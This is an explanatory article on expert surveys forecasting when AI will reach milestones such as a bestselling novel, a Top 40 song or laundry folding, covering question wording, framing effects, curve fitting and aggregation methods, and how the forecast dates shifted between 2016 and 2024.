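# Expert forecasts of AI milestones such as a bestselling novel or a hit song: how the dates moved, and why

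## The surveys and the milestones they ask about

Since 2016, two research groups have run five large surveys asking people who publish machine-learning research when AI will be able to do particular things. Some questions are about AI that outperforms human workers at everything. Many more are about one specific task, called a milestone, such as writing a novel that makes the *New York Times* bestseller list, composing a Top 40 song or folding laundry. A milestone forecast is an estimate of when an AI system will first do the task.

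The estimate consists of probabilities spread over years. People usually quote its 50% year, the year by which the milestone is given an even chance of having happened. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a 50% year of 2034 for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller, based on researchers' answers from 2019. Taken together, the respondents thought the book about as likely to arrive by 2034 as later, but they could still have given substantial probability to dates as far apart as 2025 and 2060.

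AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads from Berkeley, ran four of the five surveys under the name Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Baobao Zhang and colleagues, several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, ran the other in 2019.

### Why ask about laundry

Surveys on the general question of when machines will reach human level are much older. Zhang and colleagues knew of 19, the first from 1972, and AI Impacts had counted around 1,300 public predictions on the subject by 2018. In the newer surveys, the target is usually called high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, meaning AI that can do all or almost all tasks better than human workers can.

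High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) matters far more than a milestone such as folding laundry, but it is a poor test of forecasters. No one can check the forecasts until HLMI arrives, and by then the results will be of little use. Respondents also don't seem to have a settled idea of what they are predicting. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that asked some people when machines would outdo humans at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The answers were decades apart, although the two events seem nearly the same, and the researchers do not know why.

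It is easier to recognise when an AI has completed a concrete task, and many of the forecast dates should arrive soon enough for someone to compare the forecasts with the outcomes. Tasks also break the general question into parts. Beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice would show that a system can learn from very little experience, which AI systems have historically been bad at. Doing laundry tests robotics. Adapting another AI model without help would be evidence about whether AI will speed up its own development.

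It is less obvious that AI researchers are the right people to ask. Grace and colleagues say that these researchers are familiar with the technology and its progress so far, but concede that they are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace argues that policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than the unacknowledged guesses of whoever is making the decision. That seems a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't justify trusting any particular year, and Grace herself asks readers to treat the results as rough estimates.

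### The milestones

AI Impacts used a list of 32 tasks in 2016 and again in 2022, and added seven more in 2023. Most of them fit under five headings:

- Language and creative work: writing a bestselling novel, composing a Top 40 song, or producing a new song that nobody could tell from the work of a hit artist such as Taylor Swift.
- Mathematics: matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition (a notoriously hard annual contest for North American undergraduates), proving theorems that a top journal would publish, or solving a famous open problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems.
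- Games: beating the best human players at a particular video game, or beating novices at half of a set of Atari games after 20 minutes of play.
- Software: building a whole payment-processing website from scratch, or downloading an AI language model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further for some purpose.
- Robotics: folding laundry, assembling any LEGO set, or installing the electrical wiring in a new house.

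A few milestones are hard to categorize. One is for an AI to spend time in a virtual world and then write down the differential equations that govern it. Others involve machine-learning research, such as replicating a high-quality paper.

Folding laundry depends only on what the robot can do, but some milestones also depend on how people respond. A novel becomes a bestseller only if many people buy it, and a song enters the Top 40 only if people listen, so these milestones mix a question about AI with one about publishers, audiences and what people think of machine-made art. AI Impacts tries to remove the second question by asking what would be feasible for a well-funded lab, whether or not any lab chooses to do it. Zhang and colleagues asked instead about things that someone has achieved and made public.

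Grace and colleagues also kept every task from AI Impacts' 2016 survey on the 2023 list, whether or not they thought AI had already done it. This keeps the surveys comparable, but respondents sometimes have to forecast a date for something that may already have happened.

Separately from the task list, some respondents in 2023 estimated when machines could fully take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

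### The five surveys

The 2016 and 2022 rounds are the easiest to compare. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that almost all the questions were identical and that both rounds invited people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so authors at these two are a reasonable stand-in for the active research community. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the next round as a rerun of the earlier two. That round kept the questions but invited researchers from six venues, adding the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR.

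| Survey | Who ran it | In the field | Whom they invited | Response rate | Respondents | Milestones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI Impacts and collaborators | 3 May to 28 June 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | Somewhat above 15% | 352 | 32 |
| 2019 | Zhang and colleagues | 16 September to 13 October 2019; corrected version 10 to 14 March 2020 | 2,652 authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML | 20% | 296 usable, of 524 | Many of the 2016 tasks, some reworded |
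| 2022 | AI Impacts | June to August 2022 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | About 17% | 738 | 32 |
| 2023 | AI Impacts | October 2023 | About 20,000 authors at six venues | 15% | 2,778 | 39 |
| 2024 | AI Impacts | December 2024 | 19,874 addresses of authors at the same six venues | 10% | 1,580 usable, of 2,052 | Nearly the same questionnaire as 2023 |

Grace and colleagues checked whether widening the pool of respondents had changed the answers and found no notable effect, so the 2023 results are probably comparable with those of 2022.

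The 2019 survey is harder to compare with the others in the series. Zhang and colleagues reworded or altered many of the questions and used a looser definition of HLMI. Their definition requires machines to beat the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks, whereas AI Impacts requires them to beat human workers at every task and to do it more cheaply. A technical error also left some questions out of part of the sample's questionnaires, so a corrected version went out the following March. Of the 524 people who responded, 214 skipped the forecasting questions and a handful more gave answers that made no sense as probabilities, leaving 296.

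Unlike the other surveys, this one includes a panel sample, which can show whether individual people changed their minds rather than just how one group of researchers differs from another. Besides surveying newly drawn respondents (the cross-sectional sample), Zhang and colleagues wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Eighty-four replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. With so few people, only a large shift would stand out from the noise.

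AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the most recent round. Its summary describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, although the organisers' own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account, reports that 2,052 people answered and that the organisers then removed those they had invited by mistake.

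Fewer people answered about each milestone than took the survey as a whole. To keep the 2023 questionnaire short, AI Impacts gave each respondent only four of the 39 tasks, chosen at random, so each task drew around 250 estimates. If the 2016 respondents also had four tasks each, each task drew about 44 estimates. A 50% year based on so few estimates can shift quite a bit by chance.

The dates of the surveys also matter because language models changed between them. A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next in a passage, and can therefore write passages of its own. In 2017, researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural-network design that underlies practically all the strong language models since. Earlier designs mostly processed text one word at a time, whereas a transformer compares all the words in a passage at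 once and learns which ones affect each other. This made it practical to train much larger models on much more text.

Respondents to the 2016 survey made their forecasts about AI novels before the transformer existed. Those who answered in 2019 had seen the first transformer language models. AI Impacts finished the 2022 survey a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues note that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the first two versions of Claude all came out in the year before the next survey began.

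Survey results can take a long time to appear. Zhang and colleagues published in June 2022, more than two years after their last responses came in, and the December 2024 survey came out 21 months later, in September 2026. A forecast reflects what people expected in the month they made it, and in this field 21 months is long enough for some of the questions to have been settled.

### Who answers, and who is missing

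To recruit respondents, AI Impacts staff write individually to every author whose address they can find, describe the topic vaguely (in 2023, as "the future of AI progress"), pay people $50 and send many reminders. In 2022, several rounds of reminders raised the response rate from 8 or 9% to about 17%. About 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey.

AI Impacts cites an analysis by Hamilton (2003), who found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys but expected about 10% for mailings to more than 20,000 people. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, in 2025, had a response rate of 4%. By those standards, the ESPAI rates of 10 or 15% are ordinary or better. The results could still be misleading if the people who ignored the email would have given different answers, as they might have in a few places.

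The most important missing group is probably researchers at the frontier companies, the handful of firms that train the most capable models. According to Portfolio, the organisers think these researchers are underweighted in the 2024 sample because AI Impacts invites only people who have published at certain venues, and the companies publish less and less there. There were signs of a related problem in 2019, when Zhang and colleagues found that respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia and had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite it).

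It's hard to say how much this shifts the forecasts. Frontier researchers see unreleased systems, so they presumably expect milestones sooner. Portfolio mentions a separate project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading labs do. But the heads of labs have products to sell, and their staff may not share their views.

The evidence is better for people who took their first degree in Asia. In 2023 they were 84% as likely to respond as invitees in general, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. The response gap was larger in the 2019 panel, where they made up 29% of those who did not reply the second time and 14% of those who did. A fuller sample would therefore probably have produced a somewhat earlier date for HLMI. It is unclear whether it would also have produced earlier dates for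 the novel and laundry milestones.

In 2023, women responded at about two-thirds of the general rate. They made up only around a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't change the overall results much.

AI Impacts accepts that people who work on the dangers of advanced AI are probably more willing to take part. It puts their share at no more than 10.3%, the proportion of respondents who described the social effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Removing everyone who had thought more than a little about the subject did not change the median estimate of extinction risk, but this doesn't settle whether the same people make the milestone dates earlier.

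Everyone invited to take the surveys had published AI research. Literary agents were not asked about the bestseller, nor were record producers asked about the Top 40 song. The respondents are well placed to judge whether a machine could write a competent novel, but they have no special knowledge of what makes several hundred thousand people buy one.

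## How a survey question becomes a forecast year

In 2016, 27 researchers each gave three numbers in answer to AI Impacts' question about AI writing a bestselling novel. AI Impacts and its collaborators fitted a curve to each person's numbers, averaged the curves and reported an even chance by 2049. Zhang and colleagues later combined the curves from the same answers in a different way and got 2059. Neither group made an arithmetical error, but every date in these surveys depends on choices like this, beginning with the wording of the question.

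### The wording

Grace, Salvatier and colleagues developed the 2016 milestones by interviewing machine-learning researchers, and give the text in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). AI Impacts has kept the wording through the later rounds with only minor edits. It says it also tests its questions on volunteers who talk aloud as they answer, which helps catch misreadings. The 2019 survey used shorter versions of the novel and song items.

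| Milestone | ESPAI, from 2016 | 2019 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | "a novel or short story good enough to make it to" the newspaper's bestseller list | "a novel that reaches the New York Times best-seller list" |
| Song | "a song that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", output as a complete audio file | "a song that reaches the US Top 40", output as a complete audio file |

The important difference is that the ESPAI wording requires a book "good enough to reach" the list, while the 2019 wording requires one that "reaches" it. Anyone can look up whether a book reached the list, but whether an unpublished manuscript is good enough to reach it is a matter of opinion, and publishers often get this wrong. A mediocre novel might also sell very well because people are curious about a book by a machine. That would satisfy the 2019 wording, but arguably not the ESPAI wording.

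Neither version specifies how much people may help the system, for instance by choosing among its drafts or editing the result. For a novel, a respondent who imagined a human editor could reasonably give a much earlier date than one who didn't. The audio requirement for the song is clearer, and it excludes a system that only writes a melody and lyrics for people to perform.

The Top 40 milestone is easy to confuse with the one about imitating a particular artist such as Taylor Swift. But a perfect imitation of a famous singer's minor track might never chart, and a hit needn't sound like anybody in particular. AI Impacts has included both milestones since 2016, when their 50% points were almost the same, at 10.8 years for the imitation and 11.4 for the hit. The 2019 survey had only the Top 40 item, while the song forecast in the abstract of the 2023 ESPAI paper is for the imitation.

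### Feasible, or achieved and made public

In the ESPAI, a task is feasible once a lab with ample resources could do it in less than a year, even if no lab wants to. Zhang and colleagues instead asked when each milestone would be achieved and made public, so that an outsider could later check whether it had happened.

A task may be feasible for years before anyone does it. Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers with a catapult, may have been an example in 2022. No AI had yet beaten the best human players at an annual contest, but most of the winning AI entries came from academic labs with modest computing resources, and no large company had made a serious attempt. The contest's organisers thought the task was still too hard for AI, but without such an attempt it's difficult to know whether they were right.

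A milestone can't be achieved before it is feasible, so a consistent forecaster won't give a later date for feasibility than for achievement. For the novel, the 2019 respondents put achievement at 2034, earlier than either of the published 2016 dates for feasibility. Their date for feasibility must therefore have been 2034 or sooner, which makes them more optimistic than the 2016 respondents by at least the gap between the published dates.

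A later date in 2019 is harder to interpret. The date for folding laundry moved from 2024 to 2026 under Zhang and colleagues' preferred method. The survey can't show whether the 2019 respondents were more pessimistic about robots than the 2016 respondents, or agreed with them about feasibility but allowed two years for someone to build the machine and announce it.

Zhang and colleagues seem to overstate the case when they write that an earlier date makes a change of belief certain. The two surveys had different respondents, and only a few dozen answered each item, so some of the differences will be due to chance. It is also less safe to infer "feasible" from "achieved" for the novel than for laundry, because a mediocre book could sell as a curiosity. A few items changed in substance too. The LEGO task became easier because the 2019 version allowed specialised robotics hardware, which the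 2016 version did not. The history essay went from high-school work to a ten-page college paper, which is harder.

### Asking for probabilities or for years

Half of the respondents get the fixed-years framing. They give the probability that a milestone will happen within each of three periods, which in the ESPAI are usually 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle period as 25 years, but this is probably a slip, because the tabulated answers from 2016 use 20.) The other half get the fixed-probabilities framing and say how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the ESPAI, each person keeps the same framing throughout the questionnaire.

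Logically it shouldn't matter which one a person gets. Someone who thinks a hit song has an even chance of arriving within 20 years can say so in either format. But the two halves of the sample give different answers, as the 2016 medians tabulated by Zhang and colleagues show:

| Milestone, 2016 | Fixed probabilities: years until a 50% chance | Fixed years: chance within 10, 20 and 50 years |
|---|---|---|
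| Bestselling novel | 30 (15 people) | 1%, 20%, 62% (12 people) |
| Top 40 song | 10 (20 people) | 28%, 50%, 90% (18 people) |
| Folding laundry | 5.5 (14 people) | 55%, 92%, 99% (16 people) |
| Putnam contest | 35 (18 people) | 5%, 20%, 50% (27 people) |

For the song, the 50% point is 10 years away in one framing and 20 in the other. For the Putnam contest, the two framings give 35 and 50 years. For the novel, the fixed-years answers reach 50% between 20 and 50 years away, or at about 41 years if the probability rises in a straight line. The other framing gives 30 years.

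These groups are tiny, but the same effect appears in much larger samples. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-examined individual answers from the 2023 survey, including those about when machines could take over the job of retail salesperson. The median respondent in the fixed-years half gave a 50% chance of this by 2043, while about 85% of respondents in the fixed-probabilities half put the 50% point at 2043 or earlier.

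The effect is also large for HLMI, which isn't a milestone but has the most data. Grace and colleagues reported that in 2023 the 50% point was 34 years away in the fixed-years framing and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities framing. For 2019, Zhang and colleagues say that the fixed-probabilities framing made HLMI timelines 57% shorter. But their regression coefficient is −0.570 on the logarithm of the number of years, which means about 43% shorter if they used natural logarithms. They warn that the result wouldn't survive a correction for testing many variables at once.

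Why this happens is unclear. One possibility is that respondents take the numbers in the question as a hint about what answer is sensible. The 2019 survey offers some evidence for this, because its fixed-years framing used much nearer dates for the milestones (1, 5 and 10 years), and the usual gap disappeared or reversed for several tasks. For both laundry and the history essay, the median fixed-years respondent gave a 50% chance within five years, while the median respondent in the other half put the 50% point at ten years. For the Putnam contest, the fixed-years half reached 50% at 10 years and the other half at 12.5. The novel and the song still came out later in the fixed-years framing.

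Each group had between 11 and 26 people, so this is only suggestive. But if the hint explanation is right, some of the apparent shift towards earlier dates in 2019 came from the questionnaire. Even answers about ten years, the only period both surveys used, aren't quite comparable, because it was the nearest option in 2016 and the furthest in 2019.

Nobody has shown which framing gives more accurate forecasts. The ESPAI researchers use both and weight them equally. This is reasonable without better information, but it means the published 50% year for a milestone often falls between the years the two framings give.

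### Fitting a curve to three answers

Some respondents give the probability that a milestone will happen within 10, 20 and 50 years, while others give the years by which it will have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. To combine these two framings, the researchers turn each person's three points into a cumulative distribution function, a curve showing the probability that the milestone will have happened by any given time.

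The 2016, 2019 and 2023 analyses all used curves from the gamma family. If *t* is the number of years from the survey, the curve is

F(*t*) = [1 / (Γ(*k*) θ^*k*)] ∫₀^*t* *x*^(*k*−1) e^(−*x*/θ) d*x*

Γ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial, and it makes the curve approach 100% in the long run. Only the shape *k* and the scale θ vary from person to person. The scale stretches the curve in time, so doubling θ doubles the wait for any given probability. The shape determines how the probability is spread over time. When *k* is 1, the formula reduces to the exponential curve 1 − e^(−*t*/θ), in which the milestone is equally likely to arrive in any year if it hasn't arrived already. Larger values of *k* give an S-shaped curve, with little chance at first and then a steep rise.

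A computer looks for the *k* and θ that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the respondent's three probabilities. For example, the fixed-probabilities half in 2016 gave median answers for the novel of 10 years for a 10% chance, 30 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%. No gamma curve goes through all three points. The closest one has a shape of about 3.5 and passes through roughly 5%, 53% and 87% at those dates, so it reaches 50% a year or two before the median answer of 30 years.

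The mismatch is small here, but Adamczewski found much larger ones among the 2023 answers. When a gamma curve can't fit a person's three points, it tends to match two closely and miss the third, which in the worst cases is always the 10% or 90% point. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in seven thousand. He attributes this to the use of squared differences, which give the gap between 90% and 99.98% the same weight as an equal gap in the middle of the range, where it would matter far less.

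A gamma curve also can't represent the belief that something may never happen, because it always approaches 100%. Some respondents may have held this belief about the novel. Of the 12 people who answered in the fixed-years framing in 2016, at least one put the chance within 50 years at 0%, and at least one put it at 100%. If someone enters 0% for all three periods, a curve that starts to rise after a century fits just as well as one that starts after ten thousand years, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

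Respondents never see the curves fitted to their answers, so they can't object to them. But the fitting seems to have little effect on the combined dates. When Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass exactly through all three points, the overall results hardly changed. He tested this on questions about HLMI, full automation and four occupations, each of which had far more answers than a milestone did in 2016 or 2019, so the result is only indirect evidence that the fitting matters little for the novel.

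Another problem with the 2019 survey is that its fixed-years respondents gave no probabilities beyond ten years, at which point the median chance for the novel was only 20%. For those respondents, the part of the curve around 2034 is mostly extrapolated from the gamma formula.

### Two ways to combine the curves

The mean of people's answers is a poor forecast because there is no upper limit on the number of years someone can give, so a few very large answers can distort it. In 2023, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation was 784,000 years, while the median was 70. For the novel in 2019, one answer of 1,000 years helped pull the mean up to 73, while the median was 15.

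The ESPAI papers use the mean probabilities method, which averages the probabilities from all respondents' curves for each future year. The 50% year is the year in which this average reaches 50%. Zhang and colleagues prefer the median parameters method, which takes the median of respondents' *k* values and the median of their θ values, then draws a single gamma curve with those two medians.

Suppose three forecasters have exponential curves (shape *k* = 1) with 50% points 10, 45 and 60 years away. The scale θ of an exponential curve is its 50% point divided by the natural logarithm of 2, so the three scales are about 14, 65 and 87 years. The median shape is 1 and the median scale is 65, so the median parameters method reproduces the middle forecaster's curve, with its 50% point at 45 years.

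The mean probabilities method gives about 29 years. By then the first forecaster's curve has reached 86%, the second 36% and the third 28%, which average 50%. The first forecaster's high probability offsets the low probabilities of the other two. At 45 years, the average is already 62%.

The two methods also respond differently to extreme opinions. If the most sceptical forecaster's 50% point moves from 60 years to 600, the date from the median parameters stays at 45 years, while the date from the mean probabilities rises from 29 years to about 44.

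Zhang and colleagues had committed in advance to the mean probabilities method, but they used median parameters instead and disclose the change. They cite evidence that median parameters produce more accurate forecasts, and add that they are simpler to calculate and less affected by outliers. They also ran the original method as a check. It usually produces a flatter curve, because averaging the forecasts of people who disagree spreads the probability over a long period.

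### Why the 2016 novel forecast has two dates

The 2017 paper gives the 50% point for the novel as 33 years from 2016, which is 2049. Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result, getting 2049.5 when they applied the mean probabilities method to the same answers. Their headline date of 2059 comes from median parameters instead.

| 2016 forecast | Method | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
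|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | Mean probabilities | 2030 | 2049 | 2089 |
| Bestselling novel | Median parameters | 2044 | 2059 | 2079 |
| Top 40 song | Mean probabilities | 2021 | 2028 | 2043 |
| Top 40 song | Median parameters | 2032 | 2039 | 2048 |

The two methods produce the most different dates for questions like the novel, where a minority of respondents were much more optimistic than the rest. In the half of respondents asked about fixed years, the median chance within ten years was 1%, but the mean was 19%, because about a quarter of them gave 41% or more. These high answers make the forecast date earlier under the mean probabilities method but have little effect under the other method.

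Optimists are only part of the explanation. A summary of a group's opinion shouldn't be later than the typical answer from both halves of the group, but the median parameters date for the song is 22 or 23 years after the survey, while the median answers in the two framings are 10 and 20 years. The discrepancy is larger for sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into groups. The median answers put the 50% point at 4.5 years in one framing and 10 in the other, but the method gives about 18 years.

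This probably happens because the method takes the median *k* and the median θ separately. A person's *k* and θ together define their curve, but the two medians may come from people with very different curves. In an invented example, Anna has a shape (*k*) of 1 and a scale (θ) of 20, Ben has a *k* of 5 and a θ of 3, and Carl has a *k* of 4 and a θ of 20. Anna and Ben both expect the event in about 14 years, and Carl expects it in about 73. The median *k* is 4 and the median θ is 20, the same as Carl's values, so the group's forecast is about 73 years even though two of its three members expect about 14. The mean probabilities method would give about 21 years.

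Adamczewski also uses medians, but he takes the median of the probabilities in each year. This keeps each person's curve whole, which avoids the problem, and it gives about 14 years in the example. His main reason for choosing the median is that taking the median number of years at each probability gives the same result. He has very little confidence that it improves on the mean. He also considered the geometric mean of odds, an average that gives much more weight to extreme answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says either 1% or 0.1%, the ordinary average is about 5% in both cases, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 3.2% to 1.0%. He couldn't use it here because in nearly every year many respondents' curves are practically at 0% or 100%, which forces the combined figure to 0% or 100% too.

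The year 2049 seems to summarize the 27 respondents' 2016 answers better than 2059 does. It is 33 years after the survey, between the 30 years given under one framing of the question and the roughly 41 given under the other. At 43 years, 2059 is later than both. We can't tell from these data which of the two methods would forecast more accurately.

The choice of method matters much less for the novel in 2019, when both methods give a date between 2034 and 2035. It also affects how far the forecasts seem to have moved. The novel's date moves about 25 years with median parameters and 15 with mean probabilities, while the song's moves eight years with median parameters and not at all with mean probabilities.

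### How much a date could change by chance

The date for a milestone depends partly on which respondents happened to receive the question. In 2016, the novel question got 27 answers and the song question got 38. In 2019, the novel got 35 and the song 25, and the average across all milestones was 36.5. The 2023 survey got about 250 answers per task.

Both research groups estimate this uncertainty with a technique called bootstrapping. For the 2016 question about the novel, the computer picks 27 respondents at random from the original 27, allowing repeats, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps each person's three answers together and calculates a new combined curve. After 10,000 repetitions, the range of the middle 95% of results is the confidence interval. Zhang and colleagues plot it as a band around the curve for each milestone.

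A simpler calculation shows the likely width of the interval for the novel. In 2016, 15 people estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 50% chance of being reached. With 15 answers, the range from the fourth lowest to the fourth highest has about a 96% chance of including the median for all researchers. Here that range covers at least 12.5 to 50 years, or 2029 to 2066. Adding the 12 people from the fixed-years half would narrow it a little, but the 2016 survey's date for the novel would still be uncertain by well over a decade in each direction. An interval for 250 answers should be roughly a third as wide.

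Bootstrapping measures only how much the result depends on which researchers happened to receive the question. It doesn't account for the framing effect, the limits of the gamma curve or the people who ignored the invitation. The 25% and 75% dates in the table above instead describe how unsure the group is about the future. A larger sample would shrink the bootstrap interval towards zero without making the researchers any surer about AI novels.

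### One year or a range

Adamczewski urges people to summarise these surveys with at least two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, rather than the 50% year alone. Ideally, the summary would also show how much the respondents disagree. His own summary combines the 2023 questions on HLMI and full automation. In it, the median expert gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. The middle half of the experts' answers for 2048 range from 1% to 60%. He is more confident about showing this disagreement than about any of his other changes.

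The published charts have included ranges since 2016, but these show the spread of a single combined curve, which mixes each person's uncertainty with disagreement between people. A group in which everyone is unsure could produce the same curve as one in which half expect the event very soon and half expect it very late. The ESPAI papers address this by plotting a random selection of individual curves for HLMI. Adamczewski thinks it's better to measure the range and show it.

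He also found that people had reported the 2023 survey's date for HLMI far more widely than its much later date for full automation. He therefore combines the two into a single forecast, although he is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. Combining them makes selective quotation harder, but it also averages over the unexplained gap between the two dates.

AI Impacts recommended Adamczewski's report in a short blog post, *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, and said it made several improvements over the earlier analysis. The post also highlighted his published code, which lets anyone rerun the analysis with different choices. According to Adamczewski, AI Impacts planned to use the code for later survey rounds. The post doesn't discuss his objection to single-year headlines. In its FAQ, AI Impacts concedes that respondents disagree so widely that the average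 respondent must be fairly inaccurate, but says their combined judgement could still be good.

His advice would have changed how the 2017 forecast for the novel looked. The abstract of that year's paper lists writing a bestselling book "by 2049" in a sentence about activities in which AI would outperform humans in the next ten years. By the same method, respondents gave AI a one-in-four chance of writing such a book by 2030 and a one-in-four chance of first doing so after 2089.

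## How the expected dates moved between 2016 and 2024

Between 2016 and 2023, AI researchers' 50% dates (the years by which they gave AI an even chance of reaching a milestone) moved well over a decade earlier for three milestones: the bestselling novel, the Putnam contest, and mathematical theorems good enough for a top journal. Most of the other dates moved by only a few years, and the date for a Top 40 song barely changed. On the most direct comparison, more of these other dates moved later than earlier.

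| Milestone | 2016: feasible, median parameters | 2019: achieved, median parameters | 2016: feasible, mean probabilities | 2019: achieved, mean probabilities | 2023: feasible, mean probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | 2059 | 2034 | 2049 | 2035 | by 2033 |
| Top 40 song | 2039 | 2031 | 2028 | 2028 | by 2033 |
| Putnam contest | 2060 | 2031 | 2050 | 2032 | by 2033 |
| Publishable theorems | 2056 | 2044 | 2060 | 2042 | 2045 |
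| History essay | 2025 | 2027 | 2026 | 2026 | by 2033 |
| Simple Python code | 2031 | 2028 | 2025 | 2028 | by 2033 |
| Folding laundry | 2024 | 2026 | 2022 | 2026 | by 2033 |
| Assembling LEGO | 2035 | 2028 | 2025 | 2027 | by 2033 |

The dates for 2016 and 2019 come from Zhang and colleagues, who applied both methods to both sets of answers. For 2023, Grace and colleagues list the six tasks whose 50% point was more than ten years away. Of the tasks in this table, only the theorems are on that list, so the 2023 survey's dates for the other seven are 2033 or earlier.

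Dates from different methods shouldn't be compared directly. For the novel, the change of method accounts for about ten of the almost 30 years between the 2016 survey's date of 2059 and the 2023 survey's date near 2030. The best long-term comparison is between the 2016 and 2023 columns for mean probabilities, because AI Impacts used nearly the same wording and the same test of feasibility both times. Comparisons with 2019 are less reliable even within one method, because the 2019 survey used a different test, some different wording and different periods in the fixed-years framing.

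### From 2016 to 2019

Zhang and colleagues report that the expected dates for 13 of the 18 milestones in both surveys moved earlier. The date for the Putnam contest moved by 29.3 years, the novel by 24.7 and the theorems by 11.9. The dates for the other five (laundry, the history essay, telephone banking, translation and Angry Birds) moved later, by at most 3.5 years.

Those figures use median parameters. With mean probabilities, only seven of the 18 milestones moved earlier and 11 moved later. The novel, the Putnam contest and the theorems still moved 15 to 19 years earlier, but the other four moved earlier by at most two and a half years. The median shift across all 18 was about three and a half years earlier with median parameters and a few months later with mean probabilities.

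A third calculation uses no fitted curves. It takes the median answer for when a milestone would have a 50% chance of being reached, using only respondents who got the fixed-probabilities framing. The question had the same form in both years. The groups are small, with 11 to 22 people per milestone in each year. The table gives the change in years for all three calculations, with a minus sign where the date moved earlier. The last column counts 3.35 years between the surveys, as Zhang and colleagues do.

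| Milestone | Median parameters | Mean probabilities | Median answer, fixed-probabilities half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestselling novel | −25 | −15 | −12 |
| Top 40 song | −8 | 0 | −1 |
| Putnam contest | −29 | −19 | −19 |
| Publishable theorems | −12 | −18 | −27 |
| History essay | +2 | 0 | +6 |
| Simple Python code | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| Folding laundry | +2 | +4 | +8 |
| Assembling LEGO | −7 | +2 | +2 |

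On all three calculations, the expected dates for the novel, the Putnam contest and the theorems moved earlier by more than ten years, and the date for laundry moved later. The date for the essay stayed the same or moved later, depending on the calculation, though the 2019 question also described a harder essay.

The result for the song and for LEGO depends on the method, although Zhang and colleagues name both, after the novel, as milestones on which researchers had become more optimistic. Under the other two calculations, the date for the song moves by a year at most, and the date for LEGO moves two years later even though the 2019 version of the task was easier. Because the 2019 test for the song was stricter, researchers could have become slightly more optimistic even if the date did not change. But the survey gives no good reason to think that expectations for AI music moved nearly as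 far as those for AI novels.

For the novel, most of the change came from the sceptical end of the range. By mean probabilities, the year with a 25% chance moved only from 2030 to 2027, while the year with a 75% chance moved from 2089 to 2067. In the fixed-probabilities half, the most sceptical quarter of respondents put the 50% date at least 50 years away in 2016 and at least 20 years away in 2019. A sizeable minority had already thought in 2016 that the book might come fairly soon, and by 2019 fewer people disagreed. Respondents were still very unsure, with 40 years between their 25% and 75% dates.

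### Moving dates and shrinking waits

By median parameters, the expected date for an AI-written bestselling novel moved from 2059 in the 2016 survey to 2034 in the 2019 survey, which cut the wait from 43 years to 15. About three years of that 28-year drop came from the time that passed between the surveys, and the other 25 came from the change in the forecast.

For the novel this correction is small, but for nearer milestones it can reverse the conclusion. By the same method, the expected date for laundry robots moved from 2024 to 2026. The later date suggests that researchers had become more pessimistic, but the expected wait fell from eight years to seven, which suggests that the robots were getting closer.

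Between 2016 and 2019, the wait became shorter for 17 of the 18 milestones under both aggregation methods. The exception was telephone banking using median parameters, and laundry using mean probabilities. Depending on the measure and the method, the same answers support the claim that 17, 13 or seven milestones came closer. The figure of 17 is the least informative, because a wait should shrink by a year every year if things are going as expected.

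Even if forecasters' opinions don't change, their expected date for a milestone should move somewhat later as earlier dates pass without it happening. For Angry Birds, by median parameters, the 2016 respondents gave AI a 25% chance of beating the best human players by early 2019 and a 50% chance by the middle of 2020. AI had still not done so when the next survey went out in the autumn of 2019, which ruled out dates that held roughly 36% of the 2016 curve's probability.

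Suppose a 2016 respondent had learned only that. The remaining 64% now has to count as the whole, so the new 50% year is the one by which half of it, or 32 points, has accumulated. Adding this to the 36% gives 68% on the original curve, which it reaches in about 2022. The 2019 respondents gave 2022.8. Most of the apparent delay is therefore what one would expect when a forecast begins to fall due and the event hasn't happened. (The calculation assumes that the task was not yet feasible in 2019, which is hard to know.)

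The same effect applies to every milestone with a near date, so a shift of a year or two later is weak evidence that experts became more pessimistic. It has little effect on the novel's date, because the 2016 curve put little probability on the years before 2019. If anything, it makes the novel's move to an earlier date slightly more impressive.

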